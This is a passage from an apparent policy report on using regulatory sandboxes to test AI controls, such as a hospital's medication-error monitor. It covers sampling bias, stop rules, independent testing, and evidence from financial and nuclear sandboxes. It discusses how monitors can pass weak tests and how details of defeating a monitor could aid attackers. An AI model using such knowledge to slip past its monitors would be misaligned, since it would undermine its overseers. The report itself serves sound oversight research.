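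**An unrepresentative sample** invalidates the bound even when the runs are independent. Suppose 5% of faulty orders on a real ward give the dose in millilitres, and the monitor misses all of these. Testers who plant 300 faulty orders in milligrams will see no failures and compute a bound of 1%, although the true miss rate is 5%. Planting 3,000 would lower the bound to 0.1%, even further from the true rate. Kaur found a similar gap between two public benchmarks and 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

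*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for AI agents depend on assumptions that audits do not test, about how the agent behaves and how results carry over to new conditions. A regulator who includes a bound from such a certificate in an exit report should state the assumptions next to it.

The failures that worry developers most may be of a kind that nobody has seen yet, but statisticians can estimate the chance of meeting one. The classic method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once by the number of runs. If four kinds of failure have each appeared once in 200 runs, the chance that the next run will bring a new kind is about 2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea to help developers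 decide when to stop testing. It gives an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it. The basic method assumes that the test inputs are an independent random sample of real use, but the paper extends it to samples that differ from real use in a known way. The bound covers only failures of the system under test, so it would not reveal the chatbot on the third ward.

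### Before the trial

Two recent documents give detailed advice on running AI sandboxes. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto et al., 2025) divides the work of an EU sandbox into 29 activities and derives 15 requirements for the technical test environment. *Learning from Practice* (2025) comes from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank within the law firm Hunton, funded by the firm and more than 85 member companies. It draws on interviews with both regulators and participants, but CIPL's funders include the kind of company that a sandbox regulator would supervise, and much of its advice is about making sandboxes attractive to such companies.

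**Open entry criteria** guard against selection bias. If only well-run hospitals apply or are admitted, the trial will show only how the monitor performs there. Statistical studies of financial sandboxes have the same problem. CIPL advises regulators to choose projects that promise public benefit and are ready for testing. This is sensible if the aim is to learn about new products, but it makes the participants less typical of the market. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that regulators may judge an applicant's "innovativeness" subjectively, often by desk research. Regulators can reduce the problem by publishing the criteria and the number of applicants they turned away. If they have more suitable applicants than places, they can draw lots.

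**Fixing success criteria beforehand** stops people from changing them to fit the results. The hospital's plan already sets the monitor's pass marks, but it should also specify whether detecting an error still counts as a success if a tired pharmacist then releases the order. Kaur recommends that testers register the harms they will look for, the failure rate they want to detect, their sampling method and their decision rule before anyone decides on deployment.

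In the scheme of Buscemi and colleagues, the regulator reviews the sandbox plan, but the company and the technical experts define the test objectives together. A company that helps define the objectives can steer the test away from a known weakness without falsifying anything. In one of their invented examples, a company tests a street camera system in three rounds over six months, improving the system after each round while the experts refine the test. This is a good way to develop a product, but if the third score is higher than the first, nobody can tell whether the system got better or the test got easier. The experts would need to keep some test cases unused until the end.

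**A comparison group** shows whether errors would have fallen without the control, for instance because a new pharmacist had started work. The regulator could pick the wards that get the monitor at random and compare them with the rest. By Kaur's figures, testers need about 3,700 independent cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a control halves a 1% error rate. If the error rate is 0.1%, they need about ten times as many. Orders from the same ward are not independent, so a hospital with four wards could collect tens of thousands of orders and still be comparing two wards with two others.

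Buscemi and colleagues list 29 activities and 15 requirements, but none includes a comparison group or a minimum number of runs. A trial that follows their framework could therefore be carefully documented and still not support a claim about cause and effect.

### During the trial

**An independent tester** has no stake in whether the system passes. Buscemi and colleagues want outside experts to do the technical testing, though they also allow the company to run the tests itself under the experts' guidance. Their simpler version of a sandbox may involve no new testing. The regulator gives advice after inspecting the company's documents and what they call "controls", which are safeguards and procedures such as risk management and record-keeping. It may also accept results the company already has. A statement that a regulator has "reviewed the controls" therefore doesn't show that anyone tried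 to make them fail. None of CIPL's ten main recommendations to regulators is to use an independent tester.

**Depth of access** determines which mistakes a tester can find. Someone who sees only the monitor's decisions can count how many errors it caught. With the logs, the tester can also see whether the monitor held an order because of the dose or because the server had frozen. A tester who can alter the system can switch off one safeguard at a time to find out which ones are effective. Buscemi and colleagues' technical requirements include a tamper-evident record of the data, code versions, settings and results. This would let an outsider check that nobody had changed the record afterwards, but not whether the experts had asked the right questions.

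**Realistic conditions** keep a control from passing just because the test was easy. Pharmacists who know that testers will plant faulty orders on Tuesday will be alert that day. It would be better to plant dummy records at unannounced times, including night shifts, and ensure that no real patient can receive the dose. The test should also last long enough for people to become bored, because a pharmacist who has seen the monitor get 1,000 orders right may not read the next one.

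**Stop rules** protect patients and help keep the statistics valid. The regulator should decide in advance which events halt the trial and who can order a halt. The plan should also say when testing ends if nothing goes wrong, because people who can stop whenever they like tend to stop when the results look good. Suppose a monitor fails on one run in twenty, and after every failure its engineers make a repair that does nothing and restart the count. On average they will reach 60 clean runs in a row after about 414 runs. If they report only the last 60, they can claim a failure rate below 4.9%, although the true rate is 5%. Fixing the number of runs in advance prevents this, as does using a method designed for repeated looks at the data, like the one Li and colleagues propose.

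The testers were right to plant new faulty orders after the repair in week nine. But if they had kept retesting the monitor with new orders until it passed, a version that catches only 90% of errors would have had a 16% chance of passing within three attempts and a 45% chance within ten. An exit report therefore has to give the number of attempts.

**Incident reporting** keeps failures from going unrecorded, as happened with the university chatbot that opened students' records. A sandbox plan can define what counts as an incident, include near misses, require reports within a day or two, and let nurses or engineers report directly to the regulator. A hospital is more likely to report a failure if the regulator waives penalties only for failures reported on time.

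### After the trial

**Publication of failures** corrects for lucky results. Suppose twenty hospitals each test a monitor that catches only 90% of faulty orders. There is about a 70% chance that at least one of the monitors will catch 95 or more out of 100 faulty orders. If only the successful hospitals publish, readers will wrongly think the product is proven. If the regulator publishes a short report on every trial, including those that participants abandoned, readers can see the unsuccessful results too.

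The report also needs enough detail for others to weigh the result. Kaur examined nine public documents on frontier models and found only one measure for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard reporting, asks testers to name the threats they considered, the settings their sample represents poorly, and the compromises they made because of cost. At the hospital, such a report would say that nobody had tested the monitor on children.

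**Repetition by a second body** catches errors specific to one laboratory or team. Buscemi and colleagues propose test environments that experts can move between a company's computers and public ones and that give the same results on both. A regulator abroad could then rerun the original test and check that the reported numbers are genuine. But an exact rerun also repeats the first team's blind spots. If that team left out millilitres, the rerun will too, so the second body should also write its own test cases.

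**Retesting after a model update** prevents people from relying on an old result for a new system. AI systems change quickly, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a finding about one version of a model may not hold for another. If the hospital's agent gets a new underlying model, it may make different errors. The monitor's record of 97 catches would then refer to errors the agent no longer makes, even if nobody has changed the monitor.

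CIPL argues that participants need confidence that a regulator's conclusions will stay valid unless there are material changes or unforeseen harms. That is reasonable for a legal interpretation, but a measured failure rate goes out of date when the system changes. Much then depends on who decides whether a change is material. An exit report could name the exact versions tested, list the changes that require a new test and give an expiry date. The regulator could rerun a short set of tests after small updates and repeat the full trial only after large ones.

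### Goals that conflict

Some of these design choices conflict with other things governments want from sandboxes. Publishing results, for example, can conflict with confidentiality. CIPL recommends both strong protection for commercial information and published exit reports. It cites Norway's data protection authority, which publishes a detailed report on each project for other companies and regulators, and it advises drafting such reports carefully to avoid revealing commercial secrets. But CIPL also notes that companies may stay away from a sandbox for fear of bad publicity, and a failed test is bad publicity even if the regulator protects trade secrets.

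There are also security reasons to keep details of AI control tests secret. An exact account of how testers got past a monitor would help attackers, and developers could train their systems on published test cases. A regulator can publish the counts, the versions and the general type of failure while sharing the details only with other regulators. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep test sets under restricted access. Readers would then have to trust those bodies, which is easier within one country than between rival countries.

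**Helping a firm and judging it** are different jobs, but many sandboxes give both to the same officials. CIPL wants regulators to shift from enforcement to collaboration and design compliance solutions with participants. In Buscemi and colleagues' scheme, the regulator identifies the safeguards a company needs, inspects those it has, and advises on how to fill the gaps. The company receives guidance, not a certificate, but may later use the exit report as evidence in a conformity assessment. If the medical regulator's staff helped design the repair in week nine, they would be judging their own work when they tested it.

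An adviser who knows the test cases will find it hard not to steer the engineers towards them, and a monitor built with such help can pass without being any better at catching new errors. The simplest remedy is to let one team advise and have another team, or a different institution, run the final test with cases the advisers have never seen. Separating the roles takes more people, and Longo, Bagni and Seferi (2025) point out in *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes’ ecosystem* that authorities may lack the staff, expertise and equipment even to give proper guidance. The OECD cites an estimate that a sandbox costs a regulator about $1 million to run. A small regulator may have to choose between advising and testing, or ask a neighbouring country to do the testing.

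**Relief for the firm and protection for the people exposed** can also conflict. CIPL recommends "regulatory forbearance" where appropriate, such as comfort letters assuring participants who act in good faith that they will not face immediate penalties. Longo and colleagues consider it a problem that lawmakers so readily subject human relations and economic interests to experiments. The patients at the hospital have consented, but people filmed by a camera at a crossing, or whose job applications an AI system sorts, may not know about the trial.

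Protecting the people in a trial can make it less informative. At the hospital, a pharmacist signs every order, so the trial cannot show what would happen if the managers later let the monitor replace the pharmacist. Testers can solve part of this problem by planting orders for dummy patients and switching off the pharmacist's check on those orders. To address the rest, the regulator can remove protections one at a time, but only after the monitor has passed with all of them in place.

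Competition between states makes it harder to keep sandbox tests strict. The OECD warns that firms may shop around for the most lenient sandbox and that regulators may lower safeguards to attract them. A country that lowers its safeguards may fill its sandbox, but regulators elsewhere will have less reason to accept its exit reports.

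## Evidence from financial sandboxes

Financial regulators have run sandboxes for about ten years, long enough for economists to compare the firms that took part with similar firms that did not. In their most careful work, they found that firms that entered the UK sandbox raised more capital afterwards. Researchers know much less about what happened to the firms' customers, or whether the trial safeguards worked.

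### Funding in the UK sandbox

The best-known study is *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and a French university. It followed financial technology (fintech) firms from early 2014 to mid-2019. By then the FCA had admitted 118 firms to its sandbox in five cohorts, the first in November 2016 and the last in April 2019. The economists found 106 of these firms in PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals, and kept 56 after removing large companies such as HSBC and firms with incomplete records.

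The first comparison was between firms that had already entered the sandbox and firms that would enter later. All of these firms eventually passed the FCA's selection, so the comparison avoids setting promising firms against weak ones. The second was between 54 sandbox firms and 158 firms that never entered but were similar in age, location, industry and business status, and had a chief executive of the same gender.

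In simplified form, the main regression is:

log(1 + *y*<sub>*ft*</sub>) = *β* × *entered*<sub>*ft*</sub> + *θ*<sub>*f*</sub> + *τ*<sub>*t*</sub> + *ε*<sub>*ft*</sub>

*y* is the capital that firm *f* raised in quarter *t*, and *entered* is 0 before the firm joined the sandbox and 1 from then on. The term *θ* accounts for whatever stays constant about a firm, *τ* accounts for whatever affects all firms in a given quarter, such as an investment boom, and *ε* is the remaining error. The coefficient *β* measures the change in funding associated with entry.

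Capital raised rose by about 15% in both comparisons. In the first, the chance of raising any money in a given quarter also rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average of 6.1%.

The change in the chance of raising money is easier to interpret than the 15%. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of firm-quarters, so *β* reflects both whether a firm raised money and how much it raised, and its size depends on whether the amounts are in dollars or in millions. The economists also put the gain at $700,000, which is 14.8% of the average deal of $4.7 million, but a few very large deals pull that average up. Statistical models designed for data with many zeros gave similar results. Even so, firms raised money in only about 55 of the 908 firm-quarters in the sample (6.1%).

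The economists acknowledge that firms did not enter the sandbox at random, so they ran several checks. A firm's characteristics were mostly unrelated to which cohort it joined. Firms about to enter had not been raising more money than firms that entered later. The estimated effect also grew when the economists added controls, which suggests that hidden differences between firms did not cause it.

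These checks do not rule out bias from firms choosing when to apply. The FCA wanted firms that were ready to test. A start-up that has just finished its product meets that condition, but it is also ready to ask investors for money and might have raised it in the same months without the sandbox. Its earlier funding would look normal, so the check on earlier trends would not detect this. A comparison with applicants whom the FCA narrowly turned down would be more convincing.

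The first comparison also has a technical weakness, because its regression partly measures later entrants against firms already in the sandbox. If the boost to those earlier firms is fading, later entrants will look better than they should. The second comparison is less vulnerable because it includes firms that never entered, and its estimate of 15.1% is almost the same as the first.

### What investors responded to

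The timing of the increase matters more than its size for trust in sandbox results. The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after entry. When the economists left out the first four quarters, the remaining effect was small and statistically insignificant. They conclude that investors treat entry as a certificate of quality and don't wait for the firm to prove itself.

But an FCA test lasts about six months, so the firm probably received much of this money before it had reported its results. If a start-up had built the hospital's monitor, investors could have funded it in the first week of the trial, two months before the testers found its flaw.

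The economists' other findings also fit this explanation, and none of them requires investors to have looked at a test result. Young firms gained more than old ones, and after entering the sandbox, firms attracted more new investors, especially from the United States. Such investors know little about British start-ups, so a regulator's approval is most useful to them. Firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in law or finance, which suggests that the FCA's advice also helped.

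In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, the published version of the study, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) also report that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and took out substantially more patents than comparable firms. The higher survival rate may simply result from the extra money, since a well-funded firm can last for years with a product that does its customers no good. Patents are evidence that a firm has new ideas, but they don't show whether those ideas are safe.

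### Harm to customers and changes to rules

Hilary Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Law, reviews ten years of evidence on sandboxes. Allen, a law professor at American University, finds few independent studies, most of which measure benefits to the participating firms. One, by Jayoung James Goo and Joo-Yeun Heo, found that sandboxes helped fintech firms attract venture capital.

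She cites the FCA's assessment of its own first year, which reported that the sandbox had reduced the time, and potentially the cost, of getting new ideas to market. On consumer protection, the FCA pointed to the safeguards it had designed with firms for their tests. The existence of these safeguards doesn't show that they would have prevented a loss.

Cornelli and colleagues thought it was too early to see effects on consumer welfare or financial stability, so they did not study them. More time alone would not solve the problem, because there are too few firms. Suppose one fintech firm in twenty eventually causes its customers serious losses. Among 56 firms, that would be about three. A sandbox that halved the rate would leave one or two, and chance could easily produce the same difference. Researchers would need many more firms, or a more frequent kind of harm to count, such as complaints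 per thousand customers.

In Allen's review, the closest thing to evidence on harm and rules is fellow law professor Douglas Sarro's study of how Canadian provincial regulators handled cryptocurrency trading platforms. According to Allen, Sarro found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only when it resembled a familiar one from the securities business or had already caused customers losses serious enough to attract public attention. When the trials ended, the platforms still could not comply with the ordinary rules. Enforcing those rules would in practice have shut the platforms down, and the regulators kept the exemptions instead.

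In this case the trials did lead to different rules, but only for the firms that had taken part. Cryptocurrency may be an extreme example, since Allen argues that these businesses make their money by avoiding rules that bind everyone else. But the same pressure could arise in a trial of an AI system. If the hospital has reorganised its wards around the agent by the sixth month, the medical regulator will find it harder to say no, even if the monitor fails.

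### Whether regulators learn

Allen doubts that sandboxes teach regulators much, first because participation is voluntary. A regulator learns nothing about firms that already comply with the law and need no relief, or about firms that claim the law does not apply to them. Missing the second group is more serious for AI controls, because a developer who believes no rule covers its model has little reason to apply to join a sandbox.

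Her second reason is that sandboxes can distort officials' judgement. Officials who get most of their information from an industry tend to adopt its outlook, especially if they don't fully understand the technology. Those who have selected and helped a firm may also want it to succeed, and may be reluctant to share what they know with regulators who are testing other firms. If Allen is right, the person who knows most about a failed control has a reason not to disclose it. She bases her argument on officials' incentives, though, and gives no data on what they have withheld.

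Allen also argues that regulators can learn in ways that take fewer resources. She cites a 2019 report in which a UN adviser on financial inclusion and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance concluded that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live trial. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for the report had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. Allen suggests that regulators could learn much of the same from an office that advises firms, without waiving any rules.

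This argument is convincing for questions about how the law applies but weaker for AI controls, because talk alone would not have revealed the flaw in the hospital's monitor. But a test does not have to involve real patients, and a regulator should first check how much a laboratory evaluation can find.

Defenders of sandboxes made most of their arguments before Allen's article appeared. She quotes Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor who argued for AI sandboxes in 2023. Ringe pointed out that legislation is slow and hard to revise, while a regulator can adjust a sandbox quickly. He also argued that controlled tests can reveal risks before a product reaches the public, and that regulators and companies write better rules when they cooperate. The funding studies don't test his claims about safety and better rules.

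The Mercatus Center's *The Sandbox Paradox* offers a more qualified defence, accepting that sandboxes can lead to favouritism and make it unclear which products are reliable. The Center, which favours free markets, thinks regulators can reduce these problems by admitting as many qualified firms as possible. That would be fairer to firms left outside, but investors would then learn less from a firm's admission, so the funding advantage that Cornelli and colleagues measured might shrink. The Center also suggests letting industry groups manage entry for their members. This would be a poor idea for a test of AI controls, because the industry would choose which controls the regulator sees.

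Cornelli and colleagues support more experimentation and want regulators to publish what they learn, partly so that firms outside the sandbox can benefit. However, they caution that their results do not prove that sandboxes make society better off.

Part of the disagreement is about whether new products justify weaker protection for the public. Allen thinks they often don't, because many fintech products offer little beyond an attractive app. She is similarly sceptical about generative AI, although some of her evidence is from 2024 and AI models have improved a great deal since. A trial designed to test a control can avoid some of this dispute if the regulator leaves the existing rules in force and tests on dummy records, since nobody then has to give up any protection.

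### Approvals in the United States

The approvals that firms received under programmes run by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) apparently did little to improve the rules. The Bureau issued three innovation policies in September 2019, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB rescinds no-action letter and sandbox policies* (2022). One offered no-action letters, which assured a company that the Bureau would not take action against it over a particular product, as long as the facts were as described. Another created the Compliance Assistance Sandbox. Companies in it could receive immunity from liability under certain legal provisions and an approval stating that aspects of their product complied with the law, according to a later CFPB summary (2025). The third policy covered trial disclosures.

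Such an approval settles how the law applies to one company's product, but the rule stays just as unclear for everyone else unless the regulator rewrites it.

In May 2022 the Bureau announced that it would end the letters and the sandbox because a review had found them ineffective. It also complained that some firms had publicly claimed benefits that the Bureau had expressly not given them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB scraps no action letter and compliance assistance sandbox programs* (2022). The Bureau said that companies and members of the public who wanted clearer rules should petition for them. The formal notice, the CFPB's *Statement on Competition and Innovation* (2022), gave as its main reasons that the policies had not advanced their aim of encouraging innovation that benefits consumers and that they fell short of proper standards for transparency and participation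 by interested groups.

The evidence that the approvals did not improve the rules is therefore indirect. Still, the Bureau directed people who wanted clearer rules to a procedure that anyone can use without entering a sandbox.

The programmes also show how quickly the legal basis of an approval can change. In January 2025 the Bureau issued new versions of both policies, this time to avoid spending public resources on slight variations of products already on the market. Four months later it withdrew both the new sandbox policy, *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025), and the new policy on letters. *CFPB withdraws interpretive rules, advisory opinions, policy statements, more*, a notice from the trade association America's Credit Unions, says that such withdrawals are not necessarily final. In less than six years, the Bureau had created, ended, revived and again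 ended both schemes. A foreign regulator that relied on one of its approvals would have had to keep checking whether the scheme still existed.

### The attempt at a global sandbox

Finance seemed well suited to joint trials because many fintech firms want to sell the same product in several countries, and governments already cooperate on financial rules, for example on money laundering through the Financial Action Task Force. In 2018 the FCA consulted other regulators and firms on a "global sandbox". This led to the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), which formally began work in January 2019.

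The Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN) launched without important regulators in the United States, China, Japan and the EU, according to *Formal launch of Global Financial Innovation Network and cross border testing pilot*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Membership later grew to more than 70 organisations, according to the FCA's *Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN)* page.

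GFIN has held two rounds of cross-border testing and reported on them in *Cross-border testing* (2020) and *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022).

| | Pilot, 2019 | First full round, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators taking part | 17 | 23 |
| Applications | 44 | 38 |
| Firms selected to plan a test | 8 | 9 |
| Live tests | 0 | 2 |

The pilot ran into trouble at the application stage. The regulators had not defined "cross-border testing" because they assumed everyone would understand it. Some applicants wanted to run a test in several countries, but others only wanted an introduction to a foreign regulator. Each firm had to apply separately to every regulator it wanted to work with, usually four to six and in some cases as many as 14. Some firms applied to regulators that had no authority over their product. Few applicants were fully operational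 and ready to test, and hardly any large or international firms applied.

The eight selected firms then spent about six months writing test plans with the regulators. None produced a plan that satisfied all the regulators involved. Some were still developing their business, while others could not find the partners they needed abroad. The lack of partners was a particular problem for firms that sell compliance software to banks, because they needed to partner with a licensed financial firm before they could enter a national sandbox.

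GFIN fixed many of the practical problems in the first full round. It defined cross-border testing, introduced a single application form, and published a guide to what each regulator could do. One regulator took the lead for each firm, and firms could write one test plan for all the countries involved.

But firms still had to meet the entry criteria of each regulator in whose jurisdiction they wanted to test, and these criteria varied widely. For example, only some regulators accepted unlicensed firms. GFIN had made clear from the start that it was not trying to harmonise rules. Only nine of the 38 applicants planned a test, and two of those ran one. By GFIN's account, another six withdrew or failed to get their plans approved, which leaves one of the nine unexplained.

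The regulators had also underestimated the work. The lead regulators had to coordinate firms and officials across many time zones during the pandemic, without meeting in person. They were short of IT experts and data analysts. GFIN concluded that signing agreements on staffing, data and confidentiality before the planning stage could have prevented delays.

The two live tests began in July 2021 and finished by the end of the year. In one, securities regulators from Ontario, Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec tested software from Bedrock AI, a Canadian company, that searches corporate disclosures for signs of misconduct or crisis. All the regulators were Canadian, so the test crossed no national border. The regulators reported that the software found probable warning signs and did in seconds what would take an expert several hours. GFIN's account of the test doesn't include how many warning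 signs the software missed or how often it raised a false alarm.

When the test began, the participants had not fully settled how they would judge the software. During the test, they decided that it should become a tool for supervisors. The change may well have made the software more useful, but it left them with a different product from the one they had set out to test.

In the other, more international test, BR-AG, a Polish company, worked with regulators from Lithuania, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Bermuda on a data platform for reporting environmental and social risks. They developed three versions of the reporting model, for banks, investment firms and insurers. GFIN called the results promising and said work on country-specific versions would continue.

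Both products were tools that regulators could use themselves. Neither trial asked whether a safeguard would protect customers when something went wrong.

The two rounds together produced 82 applications and two tests. Allen reports that no further round has followed. She thinks cross-border sandboxes would probably need common legal standards to be very useful, but sees a political obstacle. Many governments open sandboxes to show that their countries welcome new businesses, and a country cannot stand out in this way if they all have the same rules.

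### Trust in results and acceptance across borders

Step 2 of the argument for an international agency is that outsiders can trust a trial's result. The best support for this in finance is American investment in UK sandbox firms, which suggests that people in one country will act on the judgement of a respected regulator in another. But these investors mostly relied on the FCA's decision to admit a firm, often before its trial had produced a result.

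Investors can also be less cautious than regulators. A venture capitalist expects some investments to fail and hopes that others will make up for the losses, but a medical regulator cannot make up for a patient's injury with successes elsewhere.

Another danger is that firms have a reason to overstate what a regulator's approval covers once that approval becomes valuable, as the CFPB's complaint about exaggerated claims suggests.

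GFIN's record is indirect evidence against step 3, the claim that states which test in the same way can accept one another's results. GFIN did not ask regulators to accept a colleague's result in place of their own. Each applied its own criteria, and most firms dropped out before there was a result to accept or reject. GFIN did get regulators to share an application form and a template for test plans, so they agreed more easily on procedure than on who could take part.

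Trials of AI controls could avoid some of GFIN's difficulties. Two or three regulators could choose a finished control themselves instead of waiting for start-ups to apply. They could also agree in advance which parts of the test the second country would skip if the control passed in the first.

Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle for them than it was for GFIN, whose members joined because they wanted to cooperate and tested products that were not military secrets.

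## Case reports from nuclear and medical regulators

Some nuclear and medical regulators, who oversee fields where a failure can kill, have run AI sandboxes and published accounts of them. Each account covers only a few examples, and most come from the people who organised the trials, so they are much weaker statistical evidence than the studies of financial sandboxes. They are more useful than those studies for understanding AI controls, because the participants spent much of their time on how to stop a faulty AI system from hurting anyone.

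### The British nuclear pilot

In November 2022 the UK government awarded the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency £170,950 for an AI sandbox. ONR oversees safety and security at nuclear sites, and the Environment Agency regulates their radioactive waste. According to ONR, nobody had used a sandbox in nuclear regulation before. The two regulators published the results a year later in *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*.

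A panel of experts from industry and universities proposed uses of AI, scored them and picked two:

- **Inspection.** An AI system would help find defects in important structures before they fail. Human inspectors, supported by modelling, find about 90% of them. The AI could recommend places to inspect, or it could decide which places the inspectors may skip.
- **A robotic glovebox.** Technicians handle highly radioactive material by hand inside a sealed box. Robot arms would take over, either steered by a person while the AI prevents collisions, or run by the AI while a person watches from a distance.

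Neither system ran during the pilot. Instead, the consultancy Adelard, paid by an industry forum, wrote a mock safety case for each. A safety case is the document in which an operator argues, with evidence, that an installation is safe. Adelard split the main claim, that the system is acceptably safe, into smaller ones, such as that it meets its requirements now and will continue to meet them. Regulators, operators and AI specialists then worked through the cases in workshops, asking what evidence would support each claim and whether a lack of evidence would rule out the project.

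The participants were testing whether the existing rules, and the usual way of arguing for safety, were adequate for AI. This was hardly a sandbox, if a sandbox is a supervised trial of a product. But the findings were useful, and the participants reached them with few resources and without exposing anyone to radiation.

The group's main conclusion was that nobody could yet put a reliability figure on an AI component, and it worried that such figures would encourage the wrong behaviour. Earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, a standard grade for how dependable a safety system is, had failed. ONR and the Environment Agency expected rigorous testing to be essential, but thought it might not support a reliability claim on its own.

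Where a failure would have serious consequences, the regulators therefore advise operators to assume that the AI will fail, by setting its probability of failure to 1. Suppose engineers believe that the robot makes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 jobs, and that such a movement would make the box leak one time in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives one leak in 10 million jobs. Under the regulators' rule, the engineers can claim only one leak in 10,000 jobs, and if that isn't good enough they have to build a stronger box. The group suggested building one that could withstand every force the arm could exert in a fault.

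This rule favours controls that don't rely on AI. If the invented hospital's monitor used AI itself, it would get no credit in the safety argument, and the pharmacist would have to catch every error. The rule also works best where engineers can calculate the strength of the barrier, which is much easier for a steel box than for a software sandbox around a model that is good at finding security flaws.

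The group advised that a system that develops a fault should go into a safe state automatically and leave the operator enough time to decide what to do. It would be difficult to train an AI system to recognise that its own camera or lighting had failed, so something other than AI should check for this. The group also advised operators to lock the algorithm and control any changes to it. Systems that keep learning while in use might help with tasks that don't affect safety, but operators would probably struggle to justify them for anything else. The group thought staff should start out distrustful of the AI, although people tend to trust technology and an operator may eventually have to justify overruling it.

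The regulators admit several problems. They had a narrow view because they studied only two applications, and they had to finish the project in eight months. Participants had to rewrite the descriptions of both applications, because one was too broad and the other too vague. The regulators replaced the original plan because it might have revealed serious problems only near the end. People who joined remotely found it harder to contribute.

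ONR and the Environment Agency also concede that it is hard to measure whether such a project has worked. They call the pilot a success partly because participants gave very positive feedback, but that feedback doesn't show that participants learned how to prevent an accident. The UK's aviation regulator had warned them that many applications fail in its own sandbox, but a mock safety case is less likely to fail because nobody has to get the system working.

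### A second round with real projects

ONR ran another AI sandbox from September 2025 to March 2026, this time starting from systems that four nuclear companies were considering. The participants again discussed mock cases and did not run the systems, but the companies supplied much more detail. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) gives these figures:

| Application | Performance | Protection besides the AI |
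|---|---|---|
| Finding defects in radiographs of welds | Target: detect 90% of the defects that need action, at 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews the images with such defects and samples the rest |
| Estimating from video how runny radioactive sludge is | Target: judge at least two of every three drops correctly | Staff decide how full to make each container |
| Picking out particular items of waste | About 80% detected at present | A gamma detector checks the items the AI has picked out |

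A company could meet the target for welds by testing the AI on only 29 defective ones, if the AI found all 29, because a system that detects only 90% of defective welds would find them all less than 5% of the time. With one miss, the company would need 46 welds. Even this many may be hard to find, since good manufacturers make few defective welds. Developers may have to borrow images from other applications or generate synthetic ones, and then show that these resemble images of the actual welds.

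So far, the developers have trained and tested their models only on images that contain defects, so the tests can't show how often the AI would flag a good weld. False alarms waste time, and a radiographer who sees too many may stop taking them seriously.

People currently sort the waste by hand, with gamma checks, and send no items to the wrong category. The company wants to use AI to sort faster without introducing errors. But if the gamma detector checks only the items the AI has picked out, it won't catch the ones the AI misses. Testing this safeguard would require planting known items in the waste and counting how many get past both the AI and the detector.

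ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed systems would be incompatible with existing rules. It stressed that it had limited information and that the systems' detailed design would determine whether they could meet safety requirements. But ONR (2026) said in its public announcement that the project had demonstrated that a wider range of AI uses could be pursued safely under those rules. Workshops on mock cases cannot demonstrate this, so a foreign regulator who read only the announcement would think the British had established much more than they had.

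### RegLab, an international sandbox

The British pilot led fairly directly to an international one. *International Regulatory Sandbox* (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025) reports that the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators tried the method together in November 2024, with the IAEA and others. The regulators looked at AI that plans maintenance and AI that writes safety documents. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) then took over the idea, and its *International RegLab Project* sets out a plan for four rounds between March 2025 and August 2027.

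The project brings together the nuclear regulators of Canada, France, Japan, Spain, the UK and the US, along with the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. It works with the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research organisation, and with an IAEA network on innovation in operating power plants. Both help companies choose and prepare the mock cases. The network is separate from the IAEA's safeguards, so its involvement gives RegLab no inspectors.

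OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* (2025) describes a discussion among about 30 people in Toronto in October 2025. In the first round, they considered a hypothetical AI system that watches a plant's sensors for unusual readings. The system could help detect faults early, but it could also be used to justify running the plant closer to its operating limits, which is riskier. If the AI only adds a warning, the plant's existing safety margins remain when it misses a fault. A miss could be much more serious if the operator has reduced those margins because of the AI.

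Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the participants wrote a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards and the environment and examined it over two workshops. According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, they concluded that an AI system used for safety should be able to explain its output in a form that others can audit. They also concluded that an explanation is not enough where the stakes are high, that several layers of protection remain necessary, and that the data behind the system must be plentiful, representative and well managed. They recommended working groups to develop guidance, including standards for checking AI systems and practical limits on their use.

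These conclusions closely match those of the British pilot, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because ONR took part in both and both groups reasoned about hypothetical systems. If they shared a mistaken assumption, no test result would have corrected it.

The second round dealt with AI agents that plan maintenance, under human supervision or on their own. About 40 people from eight countries met in Jeju, South Korea, in May 2026, according to OECD NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026). The NEA had not yet published the findings, and planned a third round, on remote operations, for later that year.

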